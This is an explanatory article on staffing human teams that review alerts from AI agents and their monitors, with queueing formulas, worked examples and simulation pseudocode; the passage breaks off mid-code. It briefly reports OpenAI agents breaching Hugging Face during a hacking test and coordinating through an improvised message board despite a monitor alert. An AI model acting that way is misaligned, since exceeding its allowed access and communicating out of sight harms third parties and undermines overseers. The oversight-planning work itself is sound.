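# Sizing human oversight teams for alerts from AI systems

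## What an alert stream asks of a human team

Organisations that run AI systems often have people available to check what those systems do. A coding agent (a program in which a language model writes and runs software largely on its own) asks for approval to run a command it lacks permission for. A monitor, usually a second AI model, reads the transcript of an agent's work and flags a passage that looks like sabotage. A Waymo robotaxi meets a situation it cannot resolve and asks the company's remote assistance team for advice. Each of these is an *alert*, a request or flag from an AI system or its monitor that a person needs to review. The *reviewer* is the person who examines the alert and decides what happens next.

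Sizing an oversight team means estimating how many reviewers a stream of alerts requires. If an organisation cannot quickly add reviewers, it means estimating how many of the alerts its current team can keep up with. The methods come from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, and from the computer simulations that planners of call centres and hospitals have long used.

Researchers use "human oversight" in a fairly narrow sense. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) applies it to people who reduce risk while a system is running. They watch for malfunctions, unsafe states and harmful outputs, and intervene by taking over control, overwriting an output or stopping the system. They may work alone or in a team. Some are experts in the task itself, such as doctors or judges, while others are trained only to spot failures. The paper also distinguishes overseers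 from users. A programmer who approves her own agent's commands counts as a user, and she has few requests to review. The staffing problem arises when a dedicated team handles alerts from thousands of agents that other people started.

Such a team is *fixed* in the sense that its size cannot rise and fall with the number of alerts. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose agents take on new clients. When a monitor flags a possible compliance violation, somebody has to decide whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory, which takes knowledge of banking as well as skill at sorting alerts. The bank can start a thousand more agents in an afternoon, but finding and training another person who can make that decision takes far longer.

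For a given alert stream and team, the question is how long alerts wait and how many never get a proper review. The latter include alerts that nobody opens, alerts that somebody opens after the decision has ceased to matter, and alerts that a hurried reviewer clears in a few seconds. Cybersecurity offers a discouraging precedent. Srikumar and Nguyen put the share of security operations staff with burnout at 71%, and describe analysts who face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss the critical ones.

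### What the AI system does in the meantime

A ten-minute wait can be harmless or disastrous, depending mostly on what the AI system does during those ten minutes.

Some systems **stop and wait** for review. During the delay, the agent sits idle, and so does anyone who needs its result. The harm under review does not grow, because the action has not happened. A stopped agent also raises no further alerts, which slightly limits the stream. A less obvious problem is that users get tired of waiting and switch the check off. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, faced this temptation. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes their two earlier options, a default mode that required frequent human approval and a full-access mode that removed the friction "at the expense of oversight". OpenAI then added a third mode, which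 passes the approval to a separate AI agent.

Other systems **carry on** while the alert waits, as is usual when a monitor reads transcripts after the fact. Delay gives the system more time to act before someone intervenes, and some of what it does cannot be undone. In July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI on 27 June. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that OpenAI traced the alert to agents using an improvised message board, and that the evaluation continued regardless.

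That case is a warning about staffing models as well as about OpenAI. If someone reads an alert and takes no action, a model of the queue counts the alert as handled, even though the system keeps running as if nobody had read it. The average wait is also a poor measure of the harm from delay in systems of this kind. Most alerts are probably false or minor and can wait an hour with little harm. A handful carry nearly all the risk, so the harm depends mainly on whether those few have to wait.

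A system can also **fall back to a safe default**, pausing or refusing the action if no reviewer clears the alert within a time limit. A slow team then lets little harm through, but false alarms halt legitimate work, and someone, possibly the same reviewers, must later check and restart each halted job. This approach also requires that halting be safe, which is easier to arrange for a coding agent than for a car in moving traffic.

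An alert can start as one that lets the system continue while staff investigate and become one that requires a pause by default. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* set out new rules for the company's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning and its actions. The goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor surfaces concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the paged teams cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under these rules, the activity can continue for up to an hour before the default applies. A person still had to carry out the pause in August, when OpenAI was working on infrastructure that would terminate an evaluation if nobody answered the page but did not yet have it in place.

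### Measuring the load: a running example

Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents at once, and each raises an average of one alert per 1,000 hours of running. The *arrival rate*, the average number of alerts per hour, is 30,000 ÷ 1,000 = 30. Suppose also that each alert takes a reviewer 12 minutes of work. This is its *handling time*, which excludes the time the alert spends waiting.

Thirty alerts of 12 minutes each bring 360 minutes of work every hour. One reviewer supplies 60 minutes of work an hour, so the stream keeps six reviewers busy on average. This figure is the *offered load*:

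offered load = arrival rate × mean handling time = 30 per hour × 0.2 hours = 6

The company has eight *seats*. A seat is one reviewer position filled at a given moment, not one employee. A week has 168 hours, so filling one seat around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, and filling eight takes about 34, not counting cover for illness and holidays. *Utilisation* is the offered load divided by the number of seats, here 6 ÷ 8, or 75%. The *backlog* is the alerts that nobody has started reviewing. The company also sets a *response target*, the share of alerts whose review must begin within a stated time.

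| Quantity | Value in the example (all figures invented) |
|---|---|
| Agents running at once | 30,000 |
| Arrival rate | 30 alerts an hour |
| Mean handling time | 12 minutes |
| Offered load | 6 reviewers' worth of work |
| Seats | 8 |
| Utilisation | 75% |
| Response target | 95% of reviews begin within 10 minutes |

Eight seats can complete 40 reviews an hour and 30 alerts arrive, but utilisation establishes only that the team keeps up over a long enough period. The two minutes between alerts and the 12 minutes per review are averages. In some hours the work exceeds what eight people can do, and alerts queue even though the team has time to spare on average. Whether 95% of reviews begin within 10 minutes depends on how uneven the stream is.

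At 30 alerts an hour, the company receives 5,040 a week, and a 95% target allows the team to start 252 of them late, with no limit on how late. That may be tolerable if the agents stop and wait, but if they carry on, the late alerts could include the only serious one.

The team in this example also could not absorb a doubling of the company's agents to 60,000. If nothing else changed, the offered load would rise to 12, more than eight seats can handle. The backlog would grow by 20 alerts an hour for as long as the agents kept running, and rearranging shifts would not fix it.

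### How large the real streams are

Thirty thousand agents is a realistic number for at least one company. On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how it uses its Claude models in its own research and engineering. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the number as over 30,000.

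Anthropic monitors these agents in two ways. An online monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds. Mint reports that this monitor analysed more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. That is roughly 21,000 blocks, or 29 an hour, which is very close to the rate in the running example. The published accounts do not suggest that a person reviews each block, but a company of this size that wanted one to would face a problem much like the one in the example.

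A second, offline monitor checks what agents have already done. According to Mint, it flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the highest-priority cases a week reach a human. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives the flagging rate as one to two transcripts per 1,000, which would put the total checked at 50 to 100 million a week.

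The gap between 100,000 and 50 is the most useful part of these figures for anyone planning a team. At 12 minutes each, 50 cases a week take ten hours, a part-time job for one person, though the gravest cases surely take longer. Reviewing all 100,000 at the same pace would require about 119 people on duty at all hours. The number of agents is the same in both cases. The workload depends on how much an automated filter removes before a person sees anything, so the smaller figure is only as trustworthy as that filter.

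If the figures of a billion decisions and 30,000 agents cover the same activity, each agent made about 45 decisions an hour, or one every 80 seconds. If an alert waits 10 minutes and then takes 12 minutes to review, an agent that carries on working in the meantime can make about 16 more decisions.

In its incident report, OpenAI sets a goal of monitoring all workloads in which a model has access to tools. Its earlier monitoring concentrated on internal coding, so the new goal adds training runs and evaluations, which will presumably produce more alerts. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of coding agent sessions over five months. About 1,000 of them triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because of OpenAI's deliberate tests, and none reached the highest severity level. The moderate alerts averaged six or seven a day and went to the Safety Oversight team and the Security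 Incident Response and Investigation team.

None of these accounts gives the number of reviewers. Anthropic has proposed regular measures of how much activity it monitors, how long review takes and how often a monitor flags behaviour, but not of how many people do the reviewing (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Some laboratory may have published a count in a less prominent place, but an outsider cannot work out utilisation from the Anthropic figures or the OpenAI disclosures described here, because arrivals are only partly public and neither handling times nor the number of seats is public.

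### What European law requires

The best-known legal duty of human oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category defined by use, so a laboratory's internal coding agents would mostly fall outside it. The text (European Commission, *Article 14*, version of 27 July 2026) requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure.

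Article 14 does not set a staffing level, a ratio of reviewers to systems, a maximum wait or a workload limit. Its only number applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. If every alert in the running example needed two separate 12-minute reviews, the offered load would double to 12, more than eight seats could handle.

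For everything else, the standard is that people oversee the system "effectively", so an organisation has to decide for itself how many reviewers that takes and should expect to defend the answer. According to the copy of *Article 14* on the AI Act Documents site, the duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include biometrics and hiring. It applies from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety law.

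## A first estimate from alert rates and queueing formulas

Queueing formulas take two main inputs, the arrival rate and the handling time, and a mistake in either usually distorts the estimate more than a poor choice of formula does. The running example uses invented values for both. A real organisation can get them from its logs or, if the AI system is not yet running, has to estimate them from what it expects the system to do.

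### The arrival rate

The arrival rate is the amount of AI activity per hour multiplied by the *flag rate*, the share of that activity that raises an alert. In the running example, the flag rate is one alert per 1,000 agent-hours.

The unit of activity has to be the unit that the monitor judges. OpenAI's moderate alerts, for example, work out very roughly to one per 20,000 to 100,000 coding sessions. According to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, OpenAI eventually wants a system in which the monitor evaluates each action before the agent executes it. The per-session rate would not apply to that system, because a session contains many actions.

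The flag rate can also drift. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates mixed teams of programmers and AI agents. In each sprint (a fixed working period, often two weeks), the expected number of escalations is the agents' completed work times an escalation rate, times a factor that grows as the code accumulates technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later changes harder. The actual number varies randomly around that expectation. In this model, the same agents can send people more questions as the debt grows. The escalation count excludes agents that review code, because their findings go into the list of bugs. Any real estimate needs a similar decision about which outputs go into the reviewers' queue and which go into someone else's.

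### Why most alerts are false alarms

Monitors look for rare events, and even a fairly accurate test for a rare event produces mostly false alarms. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) gives realistic error rates for monitors that judge whether an agent made a decision the user should hear about. Each benchmark had 50 samples that warranted disclosure and 50 that did not. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Luna, using the paper's proposed method, flagged 76% of the first group and 22% of the second. It therefore raised 38 correct alerts and 11 false ones, so 78% of its alerts were right.

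Suppose instead that only one sample in 1,000 warrants disclosure, and the same monitor reads 100,000 of them. It catches 76 of the 100 real cases. It also flags 22% of the other 99,900, which adds 21,978 false alarms. About one alert in 290 is now real, although the monitor is exactly as accurate as before. In general, if *b* is the share of cases that are real, *t* the share of real cases the monitor flags and *f* the share of harmless cases it flags, then

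share of alerts that are real = *bt* ÷ (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Catching more of the real cases barely changes the result. A monitor that caught all 100 would still send 220 false alarms for each of them. The result depends mainly on *f*, which has to fall to about 0.08% before half of the alerts are real. A test with 50 harmless samples cannot measure a rate that low, because a single false alarm among 50 is already 2%. Sizing a team from a monitor's test results requires thousands of harmless samples, preferably from the organisation's own traffic.

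If each of the 30,000 agents in the running example finished one task an hour, and this monitor read every task and flagged 22%, it would send about 6,600 alerts an hour, enough to occupy 1,320 reviewers. Getting down to 30 alerts an hour therefore requires a much more selective monitor or several filters in a row. The mean handling time is also mostly the time it takes to dismiss a false alarm, so it is a poor guide to how long a real incident takes.

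### Handling time as effort

Organisations often know how long an alert takes from arrival to closure but not how much work it takes. Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *From Hype to ROI* when they modelled security operations centres, the teams that investigate signs of intrusion in a company's computers. They needed estimates of work effort, but the industry estimates they found mostly measured elapsed time, such as the mean time to respond.

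Using elapsed time as handling time counts waiting as work. With seven seats in the running example, an alert waits 7.4 minutes on average before its 12-minute review. A planner who used this 19.4-minute total as the handling time would compute an offered load of 9.7 and ask for at least ten reviewers, although the actual work would occupy only six. The error also compounds, because a slower team would appear to have more work. Elapsed time can also mislead for other reasons, such as when an analyst sets a case aside for an hour until a colleague replies.

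Casoria and colleagues calculate analyst time for each severity level by multiplying the number of alerts by the fraction that needs a person and the effort per alert. They add these times to get the total. Their baseline is a large enterprise with 1,000 alerts a day.

| Severity | Alerts a day | Reach an analyst | Effort per alert | Analyst hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 850 | 128 | 10 minutes | 21 |
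| Medium | 130 | 65 | 30 minutes | 33 |
| High | 20 | 15 | 60 minutes | 15 |
| Total | 1,000 | 208 | | 69 |

Spread over 24 hours, 69 hours of work is an offered load of about 2.9. The 15 high-severity cases are 7% of the cases analysts see but take up 22% of their work. Applying the low-severity figure of 10 minutes to all 208 cases would give half the true load.

The effort figures come from the authors' operational experience, which senior practitioners reviewed, not from timed measurements. The authors divide each alert's effort into 20% triage, 50% analysis and 30% documentation. Documentation is easy to forget. If the 12 minutes in the running example covered only the time to reach a verdict, the same proportions would put the full effort at about 17 minutes and the offered load at 8.6, which is too much for eight seats.

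A more questionable assumption in the model is that only true positives take analyst time, because automation disposes of the other 792 alerts before a person sees them. That may hold for a mature centre with good filters, but the base-rate calculation suggests that it will not hold at first for a new AI monitor. If analysts also triaged those 792 alerts, at the triage times in the model, the daily work would rise from 69 hours to about 100.

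Casoria and colleagues account for uncertainty in their inputs with Monte Carlo simulation. For each configuration, they drew random values for the uncertain inputs, including alert volume and effort, 10,000 times and recorded how the result varied. They lacked evidence on which inputs were more uncertain, so they gave all of them the same relative spread (the standard deviation divided by the mean) and ran the simulation at spreads of 5%, 15%, 25% and 35%.

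The same treatment is useful for the eight seats. If the company's estimates of the arrival rate and the handling time each have a spread of 15%, there is roughly a 7% chance that the true load exceeds eight and the team can never keep up. With a spread of 25%, the chance is about 16%. This risk is separate from random variation in when alerts arrive, and it will often be the larger of the two for a system that has been running for only a few weeks.

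### The static test

With both inputs in hand, the simplest check is whether the work fits into the available time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes it as

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

where *V* is the number of items that need review in a period, *L* the reviewer time each needs at the required depth, and *C* the reviewer time available. The running example passes, with 6 hours of work against 8 hours of reviewer time. Dividing *C* by *V* × *L* gives what Naito calls the coverage ratio, here 1.33. When it drops below one, some items go unreviewed or each gets a thinner review.

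Naito developed the inequality for patent offices, courts and journals, and describes it as an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutional capacity. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but *L* and *C* are uncertain. *L* depends on how deep a review the organisation chooses to require, and *C* falls below scheduled hours when people are tired. *Queue & AI* (2026) reaches a similar condition for teams that pass some of their tasks to an AI system, and its measure of human attention includes the expected rework from errors that review misses. *L* should also include the repeat work on alerts that were wrongly closed and have to be reopened.

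The test also shows how long a margin will last. By Naito's formula, the margin from a coverage ratio of 1.33 lasts about 13 months if load grows 30% a year and the team stays the same size.

Passing the test does not ensure short waits, because reviewers cannot save idle time for later. Ten free minutes at 10:00 do not help with six alerts that arrive together at 11:00. If alerts arrive independently at an average of 30 an hour, about one hour in thirty brings more than the 40 that eight people can review. Bursts much shorter than an hour are also enough to form a queue.

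A planner who tracks the backlog in long steps can miss this. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* updates its queue once per sprint by adding new escalations to the old backlog and subtracting the number people can resolve, with a minimum of zero. This works well for overload. With 60 alerts an hour and capacity for 40, an eight-hour shift ends with 160 alerts waiting, and the last of them will wait four hours. The same calculation, applied hour by hour to the running example at its average rate, gives a backlog of zero because 30 is less than 40. Yet on average about one alert is waiting, and more than a third of alerts have to wait.

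### Little's law

The number waiting and the time they wait are two views of the same queue. Little's law connects them:

average backlog = arrival rate × average wait

With eight seats, the average wait is 2.1 minutes, or 0.036 hours, so the average backlog is 30 × 0.036 = 1.1 alerts. The law holds for any order of service and any pattern of arrivals if the queue is stable over the long run and the averages include every alert that enters it.

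Little's law is a good check on reported wait times. If a team receives 30 alerts an hour and has an average of 15 waiting, the average wait is half an hour. If the team's dashboard shows five minutes, it probably leaves out alerts that nobody has opened. The law can't predict the wait before the team exists, because the backlog is one of its inputs.

### The Erlang C formula

The Erlang C formula predicts the wait. It gives the probability that an arriving alert finds every reviewer busy. The formula assumes that alerts arrive independently at a constant average rate (a Poisson process), so one alert doesn't make another more likely soon after. It also assumes that any reviewer can take any alert, that each reviewer handles one at a time, and that alerts wait in order of arrival for as long as necessary. Finally, it assumes that handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many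 short reviews and a few long ones.

The calculation compares how much time the team spends with zero alerts, one, two, and so on, counting both those under review and those waiting. Alerts arrive at a rate of 30 an hour, and each busy reviewer completes 5 an hour. Over a long period, the number of alerts must rise from zero to one as often as it falls from one to zero, so the team spends 30 ÷ 5 = 6 times as long with one alert as with none. With two alerts, two reviewers are busy, so the team spends 30 ÷ 10 = 3 times as long with two alerts as with one. Likewise, it spends 30 ÷ 15 = 2 times as long with three as with two.

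If the empty state has a weight of 1, the weights for zero to seven alerts are therefore 1, 6, 18, 36, 54, 64.8, 64.8 and 55.5, a total of 300.1. The weight for eight alerts is 41.7. From there on all eight reviewers are busy, completions stay at 40 an hour, and each further alert in the system is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75 times as common as the number before it. The weights for eight or more add up to 41.7 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 166.6. The chance that an alert has to wait is then

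166.6 ÷ (300.1 + 166.6) = 0.357

For an offered load *a* and *c* seats, the general formula is

P(wait) = *T* ÷ (Σ *aᵏ*/*k*! + *T*), with *k* running from 0 to *c* − 1 and *T* = (*aᶜ*/*c*!) × *c*/(*c* − *a*)

The mean wait over all alerts is P(wait) divided by the team's spare capacity. Here the spare capacity is 40 − 30 = 10 reviews an hour, so the mean wait is 0.0357 hours, or 2.1 minutes. The chance of waiting longer than a time *t* is P(wait) × *e* raised to the power of −(spare capacity × *t*). For ten minutes, or one sixth of an hour, this is 0.357 × 0.189 = 6.7%.

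| Seats | Utilisation | Alerts that wait at all | Mean wait | Wait over 10 minutes | Late starts a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 86% | 61% | 7.4 minutes | 27% | about 1,340 |
| 8 | 75% | 36% | 2.1 minutes | 6.7% | about 340 |
| 9 | 67% | 20% | 0.8 minutes | 1.6% | about 80 |

The company's target allows at most 5% of reviews to begin after ten minutes. Eight seats narrowly miss it, and nine meet it comfortably. Eight would also be enough if alerts fell from 30 to 29 an hour, because the late share would then be just under 5%. That difference is well within the error of any realistic estimate of the inputs, so a planner should probably read the result as "eight or nine".

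The formula is more useful at higher alert rates. At 36 alerts an hour, eight seats still pass the static test, with 7.2 hours of work arriving each hour against 8 hours of capacity, but the mean wait rises from 2.1 to 10.5 minutes. At 38 alerts an hour, it reaches 25 minutes. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) plots this curve for teams of 6, 10 and 15. The larger teams delay fewer patients at any given utilisation, but all three curves rise sharply near full capacity. In that model, doctors can either confirm an AI system's diagnosis or make their own, which takes longer, so a modest change in how often they choose the slower option can lengthen waits a great deal. If the eight reviewers spent 15 minutes on each alert instead of 12, the mean wait at the original alert rate would rise to 24 minutes.

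### Reviewers who are not interchangeable

Real teams often don't meet the condition that anyone can take any alert. In Casoria and colleagues' security model, junior analysts do 80% of the work on low-severity alerts and 10% of the work on severe ones. Waymo matches a request for advice only with an agent certified for that type of request.

Suppose the company splits its eight reviewers into two groups of four, one for security alerts and one for everything else, and each group receives half of the alerts. Utilisation stays at 75%, but the mean wait rises from 2.1 to 6.1 minutes, and 22% of alerts wait more than ten minutes, because one group can now have a queue while people in the other sit idle. If every reviewer had a separate queue, the mean wait would be 36 minutes. These figures assume that specialists are no faster than generalists, which understates their speed, and specialists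 who can halve the handling time may justify the split. Even so, treating two groups of four as a single pool of eight would make the estimated wait much too low.

### Reviews of very different lengths

The exponential distribution that Erlang C requires has a standard deviation equal to its mean. Alert reviews may vary less than that if every alert follows the same checklist, and more if a few turn into investigations. The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives the exact effect for one reviewer with random arrivals:

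mean wait = *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) × mean handling time × (1 + *v*²)/2

Here *ρ* is utilisation and *v* is the standard deviation of the handling time divided by its mean. For several reviewers, a common approximation is to multiply the Erlang C wait by (1 + *v*²)/2, since there is no comparably simple exact formula.

If each of the example's reviews took exactly 12 minutes, *v* would be zero and the mean wait would halve to about 1.1 minutes. If instead 90% of reviews took 6 minutes and 10% took 66, the mean would still be 12 and the offered load would still be 6, but *v* would be 1.5 and the mean wait would rise to about 3.5 minutes, because short reviews would wait while long ones occupied seats. AI monitoring is probably closer to this second case, since false alarms are numerous and quick to review, while real incidents are rare and slow. An organisation should therefore record the spread of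 its handling times as well as the average. Most of the spread will come from a few long cases.

### Alerts that lapse

The Erlang C formula assumes that every alert waits until someone handles it. In practice, some alerts lapse first because a user cancels the task, a time limit expires, or the system resolves the question by itself, as Waymo reports happens with the vast majority of its cars' requests. The Erlang A formula accounts for this by giving each alert a random patience time, after which it leaves the queue if it is still waiting.

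If alerts in the running example lapse after 30 minutes of waiting on average, the mean wait with eight seats falls to 1.0 minute, but about 3% of alerts, or 167 a week, lapse unread. The wait falls because lapsed alerts leave the queue, not because anyone works faster.

The effect is more dangerous under overload. With 60 alerts an hour and eight seats, Erlang C gives no steady-state wait because the backlog grows without limit. Erlang A gives a mean wait of about ten minutes, which looks tolerable, but a third of the alerts lapse without reaching a reviewer. A team that reports only its average wait could miss these alerts for months without noticing. A lapse is harmless if the alert no longer needs a response, as when a robotaxi finds its own way around a delivery van, but a suspicious transcript that expires from a list still needs review.

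Lapsed items may also come back. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) studies people who seek help from SNAP, the American food assistance programme, and give up while waiting. In the Erlang A model, they leave for good and shorten the queue for everyone else. In the paper's model, congestion generates further demand. Staffing calculated with Erlang A was as much as 84% below what this model required for the same service. An AI agent that resubmits its request when it gets no answer would have the same effect, and it can do so every few seconds. For such systems, Erlang A gives a lower limit on staffing, and the actual requirement may be much higher.

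### Erlang C applied to AI agents

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, applies Erlang C to requests from AI agents. SARC is a proposed software architecture that turns legal and company rules into checks on an agent while it works. If an action meets an escalation rule, the software suspends the action and sends it to a human operator. In Besanson's example, an agent that places purchase orders needs approval for any order of €50,000 or more. The operator can approve, deny or change the order, and the system denies it if the operator doesn't respond within 600 seconds.

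Whoever writes the escalation rule also sets the operators' workload. Lowering the limit to €20,000 would send more orders to the same people, and because they form an Erlang C queue, the wait would grow faster than the number of orders. Besanson concludes that an organisation cannot choose its escalation rule separately from its staffing. This is the most useful point in the analysis, because in many companies a compliance team writes the rules and an operations manager hires the staff. The paper defines the escalation rate per agent, but the queue receives orders from all agents, so the formula needs the sum of their rates.

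Besanson judges whether oversight is real by comparing the expected wait with the *reversibility window*, the time in which someone can still undo the action without mounting consequences. If the wait is longer, human oversight is only nominal, and the paper lists remedies from adding operators to blocking the action outright. This is a much better standard than asking whether a human approves the action at some point. But the expected wait is an average, so it can fall within the window even when many individual alerts wait too long.

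The 600 seconds happen to equal the ten-minute target in the running example. With seven seats, the mean wait is 7.4 minutes, so the team passes the comparison, even though 27% of alerts would wait longer than ten minutes under Erlang C. Automatic denial removes those alerts from the queue and shortens it for the rest, which would reduce the share that expires unread to about 5%, still around 250 alerts a week.

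The comparison also leaves out the time spent on the review itself. In Besanson's procurement example, the clock runs until the operator decides, whereas the Erlang C wait ends when the operator starts. If review times are exponentially distributed with a mean of 12 minutes, 43% of reviews would take longer than 600 seconds even if every one began immediately. Reviewing a purchase order may take only a minute, so the difference would hardly matter. But if an alert requires reading a long transcript, the organisation has to compare the window with the total of waiting and review time.

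### Ten times the load

If the company grew to 300,000 agents and 300 alerts an hour, the offered load would be 60. Ten times the team would be 80 seats, which is more than it needs. Random fluctuations in the number of alerts under way grow roughly with the square root of the load, so the spare seats can too. The rule of square-root staffing is

seats = *a* + *β*√*a*

where *β* is the safety margin. Eight seats for a load of 6 correspond to *β* = 2/√6 = 0.82. The same margin for a load of 60 gives 60 + 0.82 × 7.75 = 66.3, or 67 seats. The mean wait would then be about half a minute, less than with the original eight, because a bigger team has someone finishing a review every few seconds. If the company cared only about its target of 95% within ten minutes, 63 seats would just suffice.

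The saving leaves larger teams with proportionally less spare capacity. Eight seats can absorb a 33% rise in alerts before the static test fails, while 67 seats can absorb only 12%. A large team sized by the square-root rule therefore depends much more on a correct forecast of the average. The saving also depends on alerts being independent. If one software update makes thousands of agents raise the same alert, the fluctuation grows in proportion to the number of agents and the economy of scale largely disappears.

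### From seats to employees

The figure of 4.2 people per round-the-clock seat assumes that employees review alerts for all 40 hours of their working week, but breaks, leave, illness, training and meetings take up some of that time. If 30 hours remain, each seat needs 168 ÷ 30 = 5.6 people, and eight seats need 45.

The hours that companies schedule give lower staffing estimates. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked developers of self-driving vehicles about the staff who advise the vehicles remotely. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes 12-hour day or night shifts at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. Staff alternate between four days on with three off and three days on with four off. That averages 42 hours a week, so four people cover a seat and 32 cover eight. In its letter to the senator, Tesla reports shifts with 7.5 hours of active work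 in the seat, plus two 15-minute breaks and a 30-minute lunch, on at most five consecutive days. A five-day week of those shifts gives 37.5 hours in the seat, so eight seats need about 36 people.

| Basis | Hours per person per week | People per seat | People for 8 seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora's shifts, breaks included | 42 | 4.0 | 32 |
| Tesla's shifts, breaks excluded, five-day week | 37.5 | 4.5 | 36 |
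| Running example | 30 | 5.6 | 45 |

Most of the difference between the two companies comes from whether their hours include breaks. Aurora's specialists leave their workstations for lunch and other breaks, whose length the letter does not give. If breaks took one hour in twelve, Aurora would need 35 people for eight seats, almost the same as Tesla. Long shifts need fewer handovers, but they also leave someone judging alerts in the twelfth hour of work. Both estimates are below 45 because neither company's hours allow for holidays or illness.

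Handovers can add to the total. Waymo's reply gives typical shifts of 5 a.m. to 2 p.m., 1 p.m. to 10 p.m. and 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. Each overlaps with the next by an hour, so covering a 24-hour day takes 27 hours of staff time per seat. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. At 5.6 people per seat, that would mean about 390 staff. Waymo did not publish the hours each agent works, so the real number could be quite different.

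Limiting the hours of operation reduces the number of people needed more than any change of shift pattern. Most of the remote assistants at May Mobility, another operator of self-driving vehicles, work from 9:45 a.m. to 6 p.m. If the company in the running example ran its agents ten hours a day, with the same 30 alerts an hour, it would need 19 people instead of 45 to fill its eight seats. But most companies that use coding agents want them to work through the night.

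At 5.6 people per seat, adding a ninth seat raises the staff from 45 to 51. It would cut late starts from 340 a week to 80, bringing the company comfortably within its response target. If the company cannot hire six more people, it can fill the ninth seat only in hours when somebody puts off an audit, a training session or a report.

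## Simulating a fixed team with planned and unplanned work

The estimates so far assume that eight reviewers only review alerts, and that alerts arrive at the same average rate at all hours. In practice, reviewers also do *planned work*, meaning tasks that a manager can schedule, such as auditing samples, attending training and writing reports. A *discrete-event simulation* can represent both alert reviews and planned work. It is a computer model that moves from one event (an arrival, the start or finish of a review, a shift change) to the next and records waits and workloads.

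The method dates from the 1950s and is common in hospitals. *Discrete-Event Simulation in Healthcare Settings* (Forbus and Berleant, 2022) reviewed 311 healthcare studies from 2017 to 2021. Of these, 200 dealt with running health services, including 49 on emergency departments. An emergency department is much like an alert team, since both have staff on shifts who handle unscheduled arrivals of varying urgency.

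### What the formulas leave out

Suppose the company in the running example receives 36 alerts an hour by day and 24 by night (also invented figures), which still averages 30. Erlang C gives a mean wait of 10.5 minutes at the day rate and half a minute at the night rate. Neither is quite right, because the daytime queue takes hours to build up and the night shift begins with whatever backlog the day shift left. A simulation carries the backlog from one shift to the next.

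A simulation can also test different rosters. *PixSim* (2026), an open-source simulator of fraud in instant payments, includes a team of analysts who review suspicious transfers. By default, its staffing follows the daily pattern of alerts, but it can also be kept flat. In the running example, staffing that followed the alerts would have 9.6 seats by day and 6.4 by night, the same total as eight around the clock.

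Differences in skill are harder to handle with the formulas. In the security model of Casoria and colleagues, junior and mid-level analysts share the medium-severity alerts, while mid-level and senior analysts handle most of the severe ones. Because these groups overlap, the team is neither one pool nor several separate queues. A simulation only has to check which qualified analysts are free when an alert has to be handled.

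### The algorithm

The program keeps a clock, a record of what each reviewer is doing, a queue of alerts, a queue of planned tasks, and an *event list*, which holds future events in time order.

1. **Generate the work.** For a constant 30 alerts an hour, the program draws each gap between alerts from an exponential distribution with a mean of two minutes. For the day and night rates, it can generate 36 an hour throughout and discard a third of those that fall at night. Planned tasks come from a calendar, with a release time, a duration and a deadline.
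2. **Move to the next event.** The program takes the earliest event off the list and sets the clock to its time. Nothing changes between events, so it can skip the minutes in between.
3. **Update the state.** An arrival joins a queue, a finished review frees a reviewer, and a shift change adds or removes people.
4. **Assign work.** A *dispatch rule* decides which waiting item goes to which reviewer, and whether an alert may interrupt planned work. The program then draws a handling time and adds the finish to the event list.
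5. **Log the results.** These include each alert's wait, each missed deadline and the alerts that nobody reached.
6. **Repeat.** New random draws give another possible week for the same team.

In pseudocode:

```
for each run:
    clock = 0; all reviewers free; both queues empty
    event list = first alert, planned-task releases, shift changes
    while the next event falls before the end of the run:
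        remove the earliest event; clock = its time
        if an alert arrives:  add it to the alert queue
                              schedule the next arrival
        if a task is released: add it to the planned queue
        if work finishes:     free the reviewer
                              log a planned task past its deadline
        if a shift changes:   add or remove reviewers
        while the dispatch rule finds a match:
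            if the reviewer is on planned work:
                cancel its finish; store the time remaining
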